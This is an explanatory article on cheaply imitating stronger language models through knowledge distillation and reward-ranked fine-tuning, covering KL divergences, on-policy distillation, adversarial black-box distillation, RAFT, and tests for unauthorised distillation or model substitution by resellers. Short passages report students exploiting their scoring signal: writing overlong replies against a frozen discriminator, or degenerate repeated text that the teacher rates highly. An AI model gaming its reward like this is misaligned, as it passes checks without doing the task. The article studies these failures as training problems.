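# Reward-ranked fine-tuning and knowledge distillation as cheap ways to imitate a stronger language model

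## What it means to copy a language model's behaviour

A language model is a program that continues text, and developers can train one to behave like another. They usually do this to save money. A large model answers well but is expensive to run, so its developer (or somebody else) trains a smaller model to give much the same answers. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student. In knowledge distillation, or distillation for short, the student trains on what the teacher produces, which can be its probabilities, its text or its judgement of the student's text. In reward-ranked fine-tuning, the student writes several responses to each prompt, a scoring procedure picks the best, and the student trains on those. A developer can use either method alone or combine them.

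AI companies regularly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the method "widely used and legitimate" in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post in which it accuses three rival laboratories of distilling Claude without permission. The technique is the same in both cases, but they differ in who owns the teacher model and whether the owner agreed.

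The student copies the teacher's behaviour, not its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). The student has its own weights, and because it is usually smaller than the teacher, they can't match the teacher's one for one.

### Text as a series of draws

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, use the prompt "The capital of France is". The model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary, with most of it presumably on "Paris". The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get fresh probabilities for the token after that, perhaps a full stop. A response is a series of such draws. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are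 the tokens of the response, the probability of the whole response is the product of the steps:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}, x)$$

A language model can give different responses to the same prompt, so one response is only a single sample from the distribution of responses that a copier wants to imitate.

The operator of a model can also make the draws more or less adventurous. The model first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each token $k$. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a setting called the sampling temperature, $\tau$, controls how sharply it favours the high scores:

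$$p(k) = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

If three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first token's probability rises to 0.87 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at temperature 2. The model's weights are the same in all three cases, so anyone who compares only the text could mistake a change of temperature for a change of model.

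### How training moves the probabilities

Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned general language and trains it further on chosen example responses, raising the probability it gives to each token in them. Fine-tuning for a new task takes minutes to hours, while the initial training of a large commercial model takes months, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

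Fine-tuning reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the token is "Paris" and the model gives it a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. Raising the probability to 0.5 halves the loss to 0.69.

Cross-entropy against one example token takes no account of how the model spreads the rest of its probability. Fang and colleagues illustrate what goes missing with an image classifier. The label on a picture is "cat", and the teacher gives 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit. The label carries one fact. The teacher's probabilities carry the further fact that this cat looks rather like a fox. To compare whole distributions, researchers use the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they part:

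$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

A student might swap the teacher's probabilities for fox and rabbit, giving 0.02 to fox and 0.20 to rabbit. Its cross-entropy against the label "cat" would still be 0.33, the same as the teacher's, but its KL divergence from the teacher would be 0.41.

The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose the teacher splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the student splits it 0.9 to 0.1. The forward divergence, which averages over the teacher's outputs, is 0.51, while the reverse divergence, which averages over the student's, is 0.37. Designers of distillation losses have to choose one or mix the two.

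A reward model supplies a cruder signal. This separate model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for the response's quality, such as 0.8 for a clear explanation and 0.3 for a muddled one. Developers commonly train it on human preferences. In mathematics and programming, a simple checking program can replace the reward model, and van Duijn and colleagues describe checkers that return +1 for a correct result and −1 for a wrong one. Training on such scores can improve a student without making it more like a particular teacher, unless the teacher assigns the scores.

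Low-rank adapters cut the cost of this training by reducing how many numbers it adjusts. The developer freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, whose product is added to a large weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it holds 65,536, or about 0.4 per cent as many.

### What the copier can see

The copier's access to the teacher is the first limit on how much of the teacher's distribution a student can learn from. A copier who has the teacher's weights can run the teacher on any text, including text the student wrote, and read the probability of every token. Developers distilling their own models have this access, as does anyone working from a model whose weights are public. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls this white-box access and notes that some white-box methods also align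 the student's internal activations with the teacher's.

The next kind of access is a service that keeps the weights private but returns some token probabilities along with its text. Companies sell this access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send prompts and receive responses. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tabulates what the main providers offered in March 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for the 20 likeliest tokens at each step, Google's Vertex AI for the top five, and Mistral and Anthropic for none. Several large providers had by then restricted related features, after researchers showed that customers could use them to reconstruct the full distribution. That table is now old, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that most of the leading models do not expose their logits at all.

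That leaves text, which comes in two grades. Many current models write out a long reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that comes before the final answer. For a student the trace can be worth far more than the answer. If the answer to a mathematics problem is "42", the answer alone gives the student a token or two to imitate, while the trace may run to thousands and contains the method. Van Duijn and colleagues point to OpenThoughts, a dataset of worked reasoning in mathematics, science and code that its makers distilled from stronger models. (Fang and colleagues add a caution: traces can be noisy, wordy and full of one model's mannerisms, so exact imitation may teach the wrong thing.)

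The companies with the strongest closed models mostly withhold the raw reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written for o3 and o4-mini, says that programmers will see only summaries of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a newer guide that recommends GPT-5.5, also describes the reasoning tokens as internal. Anthropic sends Claude's reasoning to API customers in encrypted blocks. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, any readable text that comes with them is a summary, and many Claude models omit even that by default. Open-weight models are the exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to work with the full trace of its open-weight gpt-oss models, but says that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this for now.

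A copier that sees only final answers has the least information to work with. In principle it could estimate the teacher's token probabilities by asking the same question many times, but a token with a probability of 0.02 turns up about once in 50 draws, and those draws cover only one position after one exact run of preceding text. In practice the copier collects many answers and runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on them. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* lists the drawback as the loss of "dark knowledge", a common name for the information in the probabilities of the tokens that the teacher did not choose.

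### Three meanings of a good copy

Calling a student model "as good as" its teacher could mean that the two produce the same distribution of outputs, which researchers call fidelity. It could also mean that the student matches the teacher's test scores, or just its style, such as its tone, layout and phrasing. People switch between these meanings, although evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

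A student with perfect fidelity would give every token the same probability as the teacher after every possible text, so it would also match the teacher's scores and style. Small students don't get that far, and near-fidelity doesn't guarantee similar scores. Suppose that a student is working through a 1,000-token solution, that it has a 99.9 per cent chance of staying on a sound path at each token, and that it can never recover once it leaves. It would reach the right answer only 37 per cent of the time. Real models sometimes catch their own mistakes, so this figure is too low, but errors can still compound because, as Fang and colleagues explain, an early mismatch changes the text on which every later prediction depends.

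Skill doesn't require fidelity. A typical test scores only the final answer, so the student that swapped fox and rabbit would pass any test that scored only the most likely animal. Equal scores also don't mean the same mistakes, since two models that each get 80 questions right out of 100 may have as few as 60 correct answers in common. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, calls the inference from equal scores to equal capabilities the "retention assumption" and argues that it is logically invalid, because a score constrains only what the test measures. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) and *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) both cite earlier experiments in which students performed well but still disagreed substantially with their teachers.

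*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) describes a well-known case of models copying style without skill. Human raters liked the models, which were trained on ChatGPT's outputs, but on standard benchmarks they looked no better than their base models. They wrote in ChatGPT's fluent, confident manner, though their answers were less factual than ChatGPT's. More imitation data brought the style closer, while for the models trained on broad imitation data, accuracy on a test of factual questions stayed flat or fell.

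That result is more than three years old and should not be taken as a general rule about distillation. Fang and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, as evidence that complex reasoning does transfer to much smaller students when they train on the teacher's worked solutions. The lesson about method from 2023 still holds, however. Reading a student's answers and finding them familiar is a poor way to judge how much it can do.

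### Two questions for a detective

Copying raises two separate detection problems. In the first, a company suspects that a start-up trained its chat assistant on answers from the company's own model, and a provenance test tries to determine whether it did. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, define the task as deciding whether a model learned from the outputs of any teacher on a list of candidates, and if so, which. They found this very hard to do from the suspect model alone and much easier when they could compare it with an earlier version of the same model.

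A positive result on a provenance test would not by itself show that anyone did anything wrong. DeepSeek distilled six models from its own R1, and a perfect test would flag all six.

The second problem is knowing which model is running now. A researcher who pays a reseller for access to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash may be getting answers from a different model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited unofficial resellers in *Real Money, Fake Models*. On a set of medical questions, the official Gemini service scored 83.82 per cent, while the resellers' versions scored about 37 per cent. Something was clearly wrong, but a low score can't identify the model that produced it. Zhang and colleagues report evidence of substitution only where the responses match the fingerprint of a specific different model, and they treat even a match as supporting evidence rather than proof.

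A substitution test is an attempt to settle such cases. Cai and colleagues give the formal version. Let $P_{\text{spec}}$ be the output distribution of the advertised model and $P_{\text{actual}}$ that of the service. The provider is honest if

$$P_{\text{actual}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x)$$

for every prompt $x$ that users might send. The impostor could be a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, a fine-tuned variant, or a compressed version of the advertised model that stores its weights at lower precision.

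A tester who applied the equation literally would also accuse some honest providers. For example, a company that runs the advertised model at a temperature of 0.7, when the tester assumed 1, has a different output distribution even though it hasn't cheated anyone. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore tests the looser hypothesis that the advertised model would have produced the text under some legitimate combination of temperature, repetition penalty, default instructions and other settings. This is fairer, but it also makes cheating harder to detect, particularly when a provider sends only a small share of requests to the cheaper model.

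Substitution and distillation can each occur without the other. A company that sells a student under its own name hasn't substituted anything, whatever data it trained on, and a reseller that secretly swaps in a free model hasn't distilled anything. Both occur when a provider advertises the teacher but serves a student distilled from it. In that case, the closer the student's distribution is to the teacher's, the harder the substitution is to detect, but the stronger the evidence that the student learned from the teacher.

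## Distillation: learning from the teacher's probabilities, text and corrections

The modern form of distillation predates chatbots built on language models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to replace a large neural network, or the average of several, with one small enough to run for many users. They trained the small network on the probabilities that the large one gave to every possible label, which they called soft targets. An ordinary label is a hard target because it puts all the probability on one answer. Soft targets also show how likely the wrong labels are relative to each other. For a picture of a cat that looks somewhat like a fox, for example, they might give "fox" a higher probability than other wrong labels.

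### Soft targets and temperature

The informative ratios often sit among very small numbers. Shown one handwritten 2, a network might put the chance of a 3 at one in a million and the chance of a 7 at one in a billion, and for another 2 it might do the reverse. A student could get both numbers badly wrong at almost no cost, because the loss weights each label by the teacher's probability for it. Hinton and colleagues therefore raise the softmax temperature of both networks during training. At a temperature of 20, the 3 gets half as much probability as the 2, and the 7 a little over a third as much, so the difference between them now affects the loss. The student goes back to temperature 1 once training is over. (The formula is the one for sampling temperature, but here nobody is sampling anything.)

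Write $p^{\tau}$ and $q^{\tau}$ for the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature $\tau$, and $c$ for the correct label. The full loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-w)\,\ln q^{1}_{c} \;-\; w\,\tau^{2}\sum_k p^{\tau}_k \ln q^{\tau}_k$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy against the correct label, and the second is cross-entropy against the soft targets. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with most of the weight $w$ on the second term. Raising the temperature shrinks the soft targets' gradient with respect to the student's logits by roughly $1/\tau^2$, so the factor $\tau^2$ keeps the balance between the two terms roughly constant when the temperature changes.

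At very high temperatures, training on soft targets amounts to copying the teacher's logits directly, which isn't always desirable. Student networks with 300 or more units in each of two layers did about equally well at any temperature above 8, but one with 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4. At these lower temperatures, labels that the teacher gives very low probability have little effect on the loss, and a very small student seems to do better without them.

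Soft targets greatly improved a small network's recognition of handwritten digits. It made 146 test errors when it trained on labels alone, and 74 when it also matched the soft targets of a large network that made 67. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test after the researchers corrected a single number, its bias against answering "3". It had presumably learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

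A student picks up the teacher's errors in the same way. Fang and colleagues point out that a teacher with badly calibrated probabilities (for example, one that is right only half the time when it gives an answer a probability of 0.9) trains the student towards the wrong targets. A slightly less accurate teacher can be better to copy if its probabilities are better calibrated.

In a language model, the labels are the tokens of the vocabulary, and the same loss applies at every position in a text. Kim and Rush (2016) call this word-level distillation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, a paper on translation models. They tried temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2, and 1 worked best, perhaps because next-word probabilities are already fairly spread out. The examples below use a temperature of 1 unless stated otherwise.

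Suppose that only three tokens could come next. The teacher gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The forward KL divergence is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.3}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2}\approx 0.085$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The reverse divergence is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.2}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1}\approx 0.092$$

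Training on soft targets reduces the forward KL divergence. Each step moves a token's logit in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's. In this example, that difference is 0.2 for the first token and -0.1 for each of the other two, so the first logit goes up and the other two each go down by half as much.

### When only the text is available

A copier who can't see the probabilities gets one token from that position and trains the student on it with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Averaged over many draws from the teacher, this loss splits into two parts:

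$$-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k \;=\; -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

In the example, the average loss of 0.887 is the sum of the teacher's entropy, 0.802, and the forward KL divergence, 0.085. The entropy measures how unpredictable the teacher's choice is, and the student can't change it. Reducing the loss on the teacher's text is therefore the same, on average, as reducing the forward KL divergence. With unlimited capacity and unlimited text, a student would learn the teacher's exact distribution, just as it would with soft targets. The identity also holds for whole responses, with the sum running over every response the teacher could give.

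The copier loses precision. The table shows how far one training step moves each logit in the example, in the same units as before.

| What the student sees | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's probabilities | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| The teacher wrote the first token (70% of draws) | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| The teacher wrote the second token (20%) | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
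| The teacher wrote the third token (10%) | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |

The bottom three rows average out to the top one, but in three draws out of ten the student moves away from the teacher's most probable token. With a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, most of the alternatives are never sampled at a given position.

This noise can do harm even when the student has nothing to learn. In *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B on text it had written itself. Teacher and student were identical, so the average update should have been zero, but the model got worse at following instructions at any practical learning rate. The researchers suggest that every finite batch of text differs slightly from the distribution it was sampled from, so training on it shifts the model a little and the remaining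 text no longer quite matches what the model would write.

The identity also requires a fair sample of the teacher's text, which people training a student don't always use. In a method they called sequence-level distillation, Kim and Rush trained the student on something close to the teacher's single most likely translation of each sentence. They found it with beam search, which keeps a handful of the most probable partial sentences at each step and extends them. Their English–German teacher assigned, on average, 1.3 per cent of its probability to the translation it reached by always taking the most likely next word. The distilled student assigned 16.9 per cent to the translation it reached the same way, while a model of the same size trained on human translations assigned 0.9 per cent to its own.

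The student learned a far narrower distribution than the teacher's, but translated much better than the undistilled model. Kim and Rush suspect that a small model does well to use its limited capacity on outputs near the teacher's most likely one and ignore the rest. This suits translation, but the student reproduces the teacher's full range poorly. Sampling the teacher at a low temperature also narrows the distribution. At a temperature of 0.5, teacher probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and the student learns these instead.

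Researchers now use the name "sequence-level distillation" for supervised fine-tuning on any text a teacher has generated, whether or not it was the teacher's most likely output. *SODA* (2026), a paper on copying models such as GPT-5 and Claude through their public interfaces, describes it as a simple, stable method and the standard baseline for that setting.

### Where a small student goes wrong

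A student too small to reproduce its teacher must differ from it somewhere, and the choice of divergence affects where. Suppose the teacher has two good ways of opening a reply. It uses each 49.5 per cent of the time and produces a garbled mixture of the two the remaining 1 per cent. Suppose also that the student is too small to keep the two openings separate. It can either spread its probability evenly over the first opening, the second and the garbled mixture, or mostly settle on the first, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05.

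| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Garbled openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.36 | 0.91 | 33% |
| Settled on one opening | 0.82 | 0.50 | 5% |

Forward KL is lower for the student that writes garble a third of the time. It weights each discrepancy by the teacher's probability, so neglecting the second opening, which the teacher uses half the time, adds a lot to the total, while excess garble adds little directly. Reverse KL weights by the student's probability. If a third of the student's openings are garble that the teacher almost never writes, the garble adds about 1.17 to the total. Researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in the distribution.

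In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue that the difference matters more for language models than for classifiers. A classifier usually chooses among a few labels, whereas an open-ended prompt has more good answers than a small model can represent. Under forward KL, a small model therefore gives substantial probability to text that the teacher would hardly ever write. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) say that this can lead to hallucination.

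Reverse KL has a cost of its own, which is variety. Agarwal and colleagues measured how much a student's summaries varied as they moved from forward to reverse KL, and the variety fell steadily. They also tried compromises between the two, from a family called the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + (1-\beta)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m=\beta p+(1-\beta)q$$

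The generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence behaves like forward KL when $\beta$ is near 0 and like reverse KL when it is near 1. It also stays finite when one model gives zero probability to something the other model writes. No setting was best on every task. The main comparison used $\beta=0.1$ for translation and plain forward KL for summaries and arithmetic, so the case for reverse KL is weaker than the toy example makes it look.

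### Mistakes the teacher never makes

Changing the divergence doesn't help with a separate problem, which is that the student has been training on text it didn't generate. Suppose the teacher never miscopies a number from one line of a calculation to the next, so its worked solutions never show how to notice and recover from that mistake. The weaker student does sometimes miscopy a number, and it then has to continue from text unlike anything in its training data, which makes another error more likely.

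This mismatch is usually called exposure bias. It affects soft targets as much as plain text, because the teacher's probabilities are also computed on text that the student didn't write. Adding more of the teacher's solutions won't fix it, because the teacher doesn't produce the missing examples. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves in positions that a beginner rarely reaches.

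### On-policy distillation

Researchers in robotics met the same problem when they trained machines to imitate an expert, and one of their solutions was to let the learner act and have the expert label the situations it got into. Agarwal and colleagues brought this idea to language models. In reinforcement learning a "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, which here is the student, so on-policy distillation is distillation on text the student has written. Thinking Machines Lab's version goes like this:

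1. The student writes a response to a prompt, and the software records the probability $q$ that it gave to each token it chose.
2. The teacher processes the finished text in a single pass, which yields the probability $p$ that it would have given to each of those tokens at the same point.
3. The software scores each token as $\ln p - \ln q$. The score is positive where the teacher found the token more likely than the student did, and negative where the teacher found it less likely.
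4. A training step makes tokens with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less so. The updated student then writes new responses.

In the three-token example, the student's first token scores +0.34, its second −0.41 and its third −0.69. The average, weighted by how often the student chooses each token (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), is −0.092, which is the negative of the reverse KL divergence. The four steps therefore reduce reverse KL in the contexts that the student's own writing produces. The teacher doesn't have to generate any text, and training can use unfinished responses because every token has its own score.

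The post includes a real example, a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The correct answer is zero, because they melt. A small Qwen3 student answered it as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. A much larger Qwen3 teacher gave its heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the misguided phrases. It didn't penalise the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text. Grading only the final answer would have shown that the student failed, but not where its reasoning went wrong.

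Agarwal and colleagues' own method, generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), is more flexible. Each training step uses text generated by the student with probability $\lambda$, and text from a fixed dataset otherwise. GKD then compares the teacher's and student's probabilities over the whole vocabulary at every position, using a divergence the developer chooses. On-policy training and reverse KL are thus separate choices, although later work often combines them. For example, GKD with $\lambda=1$ and forward KL trains the student on its own text while still pushing it to cover every token the teacher might produce next.

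GKD also treats the student's text as fixed. Training adjusts the student's next-token probabilities at each point, without accounting for how an early word led to problems later. Agarwal and colleagues say this keeps training stable and computationally efficient. MiniLLM does account for later effects. It credits each token with the sum of the scores from that point to the end of the response, so a word gets less credit if it leads to text that the teacher rates as improbable.

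That is closer to the true objective, but it caused Gu and colleagues three problems. First, the sums were very noisy, so the researchers calculated the part of the signal due to the immediate next token exactly, by summing over the vocabulary. Second, the sums favoured short responses. A token's average score can't be positive, because it is minus a KL divergence, so each extra token tends to lower the total, and the student drifted towards empty responses. Dividing by length fixed this. Third, small students sometimes produced degenerate text, such as one repeated phrase, to which the teacher gave high probability. Gu and colleagues dealt with this by drawing the training text from a blend of 80 per cent student and 20 per cent teacher.

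The last of these problems is hard to reconcile with Thinking Machines Lab's description of reverse KL as "unhackable". The company reasons that a low divergence always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. This is true, but the teacher can also assign high probability to a repeated phrase once it has occurred a few times. Stronger teachers and students may have this problem less often, but the score still measures how likely the teacher would be to write a piece of text, which is only a stand-in for the text's quality.

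On-policy distillation needs a reasonably competent student, because the teacher can only reward useful sentences that the student writes. Agarwal and colleagues start from students that have already had supervised fine-tuning. So does Thinking Machines Lab in its main mathematics experiment, where Qwen3-8B-Base was first trained on 400,000 prompts with worked solutions from another model. Fine-tuning on text, which corresponds to minimizing forward KL, can introduce words and methods that the student would never have produced, and the on-policy stage then selects among what the student can already do.

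The company also found that on-policy distillation can work well with very few prompts. In one run, the student wrote 5,120 solutions to a single mathematics problem over 20 training steps and approximately matched the teacher on a separate competition test. Reinforcement learning on one problem often teaches a model only to memorise the answer. Here, the teacher scored every token of every attempt, which provided much more information than the answer alone.

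The teacher needn't be larger than the student. In one experiment, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on internal company documents damaged its ability to follow instructions. Training it with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher restored most of that ability.

### Refinements in 2026

By 2026 the developers of several leading open models, including Qwen3 and GLM-5, were using on-policy distillation, and researchers had begun to study why it sometimes fails. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for success. Teacher and student should have compatible "thinking patterns", and the teacher must be able to do something the student hasn't already met in training, which a higher test score doesn't guarantee. The biggest teacher available may therefore not be the best choice, which agrees with Fang and colleagues' point about calibration. If a run is failing, the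 developer can fine-tune the student on the teacher's text before distillation, or choose prompts that suit the teacher better.

*On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about the paper *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, reports that the token-by-token score is also surprisingly brittle on long responses. The score is noisy. In the three-token example, a single draw gives a penalty of −0.34, 0.41 or 0.69, while the true divergence is 0.092. GKD avoids this noise by comparing probabilities over the whole vocabulary, but it needs the teacher's probability for every token instead of just one.

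On-policy training also uses up text quickly, because a response stops being on-policy as soon as the student changes. *An RL View of OPD* (2026) proposes a least-squares objective that lets the developer reuse older responses. It builds on a link between distillation and reinforcement learning, which is visible if one rearranges the reverse divergence:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\ln p(y)\big] + H(q)$$

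The first term on the right rewards the student for writing text to which the teacher assigns high probability, and the second, the student's entropy, is a bonus for varied output. Distillation with reverse KL is therefore reinforcement learning with the teacher's log-probability as the reward.

Other work changes how much each token counts. *EGAD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns to soft targets on fixed text and uses the teacher's entropy to estimate each token's difficulty. Early in training, the loss gives more weight to tokens on which the teacher is confident, and later to tokens on which it is unsure. For the uncertain tokens, the student also has to match some of the teacher's internal activations. The temperature varies too, and the paper aims to keep it near its minimum wherever the teacher is confident. But the formula applies a sigmoid to the entropy, which is never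 negative, so even the most confident token gets a temperature at least halfway up the range. The method still did modestly better than MiniLLM in the paper's own tests, so the exact schedule may not matter much.

### When the vocabularies don't match

Every method that compares probabilities token by token assumes that teacher and student divide text into the same tokens, but models from different families generally don't. One model's vocabulary might contain "distillation" as a single token, while another's has "dist" and "illation". The first model then produces one probability distribution for the word where the second produces two, and the distributions cover different sets of tokens.

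A developer can partly get round this by comparing the probabilities of longer stretches of text. If one model gives "distillation" a probability of 0.3, and the other gives "dist" 0.5 and then "illation" 0.8, the fair comparison is between 0.3 and 0.4 (0.5 × 0.8). This works for the words in the text, but it doesn't recover the probabilities of the other words either model might have written, which provide most of the value of soft targets. Plain fine-tuning on the teacher's text avoids this problem because the student's software splits the text up in its own way.

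A related problem arises when only the teacher's few most likely tokens are available at each step. According to Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl*, a guide to the company's training software, forward KL then uses the teacher's highest-ranked tokens, and reverse KL uses the student's. A service that returns the teacher's top 20 tokens therefore supplies what forward KL needs. It may not supply what reverse KL needs, because the student's preferred token may fall outside those 20, especially if it is a bad choice.

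### On-policy learning from a text-only teacher

When a service returns only text, the copier has no teacher probabilities for scoring the student's writing. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, from Microsoft Research, instead trains a separate model, the discriminator, to serve as a reward model. The discriminator learns to score the teacher's responses higher and the student's lower, while the student learns to raise its own score. The researchers call this method generative adversarial distillation (GAD).

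They collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The discriminator started as a copy of the student with an extra output for the score. If $D(y_T)$ and $D(y_S)$ are its scores for the teacher's and student's responses to the same prompt, its loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\big(D(y_T)-D(y_S)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, and it falls to 0.13 when the teacher's response scores 2 higher. The student writes eight responses to each prompt, and a reinforcement-learning step makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Then the discriminator trains on the new responses, and the cycle repeats.

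The discriminator has to keep learning as the student trains. When the researchers froze it, the student began exploiting a weakness after about 300 steps by writing extremely long responses, up to 1,300 tokens. When they kept updating the discriminator, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. Both models also need a warm-up on the teacher's text. Without one, the discriminator either can tell the student's text from the teacher's too easily at the start or is too weak to give useful feedback.

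In a toy experiment, a student limited to a single bell curve had to imitate a distribution with several peaks. GAD concentrated the student on one peak it could fit, while fine-tuning on samples spread it across all of them. The discriminator thus seems to produce the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL without the teacher's probabilities. GAD also works when the teacher and student have different tokenizers. It beat ordinary fine-tuning in seven of eight comparisons when two Llama students were trained on answers from a Qwen teacher.

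GAD's best student came close to GPT-5-Chat on a chat test scored by GPT-4o, but training against a discriminator had not made its replies indistinguishable from GPT-5-Chat's. They averaged 439 tokens against GPT-5-Chat's 329, a gap that even a simple detector could pick up. The student fine-tuned only on the teacher's text averaged 319 tokens and shared more short runs of words with GPT-5-Chat. It was the closer copy on these surface measures, even though GPT-4o scored its answers lower.

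GAD trains its discriminator on the student's newest responses, so the meaning of a given score shifts whenever the student changes. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps some comparisons in the discriminator's training data over time to steady the score, while the student still trains on fresh text. The paper also lists two methods that don't use a discriminator. In OVD, the teacher gives the student's response a score in words, and ROPD writes a marking scheme for each prompt. Like GAD, both methods judge the response as a whole, so the student learns how good its answer was but not which words made it worse.

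## Reward-ranked fine-tuning: training on the best-scored samples

A developer who can score whole responses can fine-tune a model on the best-scored samples, without a discriminator or a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) named this method in *RAFT*, short for "reward ranked fine-tuning". They wanted a simpler way to fit chatbots to human preferences, and their main experiments used no teacher model. The method is a form of imitation only when a teacher supplies the samples or the scores.

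### The RAFT loop

Each round of RAFT has three steps:

1. The model writes $K$ responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring response to each prompt.
3. The model trains on the kept responses with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

The updated model then writes responses to a new batch, and the rounds continue until the average reward stops rising. Only the order of the scores matters, not their size. Because the steps run separately, the computer needs to hold only one model at a time. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning method for chatbots in 2023, typically needs four: the model in training, a frozen copy of the original, the reward model and a "critic" that predicts future reward.

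Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. They used HH-RLHF, a set of 112,000 prompts, each with two replies and a label showing which one people preferred. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred replies and trained a smaller reward model, which picked the preferred reply in 75 per cent of held-out pairs. Then they ran RAFT with 2,048 prompts per round and 32 responses to each. In the results below, perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the preferred replies, so lower is better.

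| Model | Average reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 0.77 | 3.78 |
| After PPO | 2.08 | 4.16 |
| After RAFT | 2.29 | 4.03 |

Human judges compared the two trained models on 100 prompts and preferred RAFT's reply on 66 and PPO's on 14. Against a PPO model with a weaker penalty for drifting from the original, RAFT won by less, 44 to 32. RAFT took between five and seven hours to train, depending on $K$, and the fastest PPO run took 8.7 hours. The comparison wasn't quite even, because PPO ran out of memory and had to use low-rank adapters, while RAFT could update the whole model.

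These results date from 2023, and the model is now obsolete, but developers still use the loop. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers Meta's models two generations later, describes drawing 10 to 30 responses per prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round, and using a reward model to select among them.

### STaR, ReST and other relatives

Several similar methods appeared in 2022 and 2023, and people often use the names loosely. The methods differ in where the samples come from, which samples the developer keeps and which model trains on them.

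The oldest of these methods is STaR, the "self-taught reasoner" of Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). The model writes one chain of reasoning for each problem, always choosing the most likely next token, and the developer keeps the reasoning if the answer is right. If the answer is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer as a hint. If the new reasoning reaches that answer, the developer adds it to the training data without the hint.

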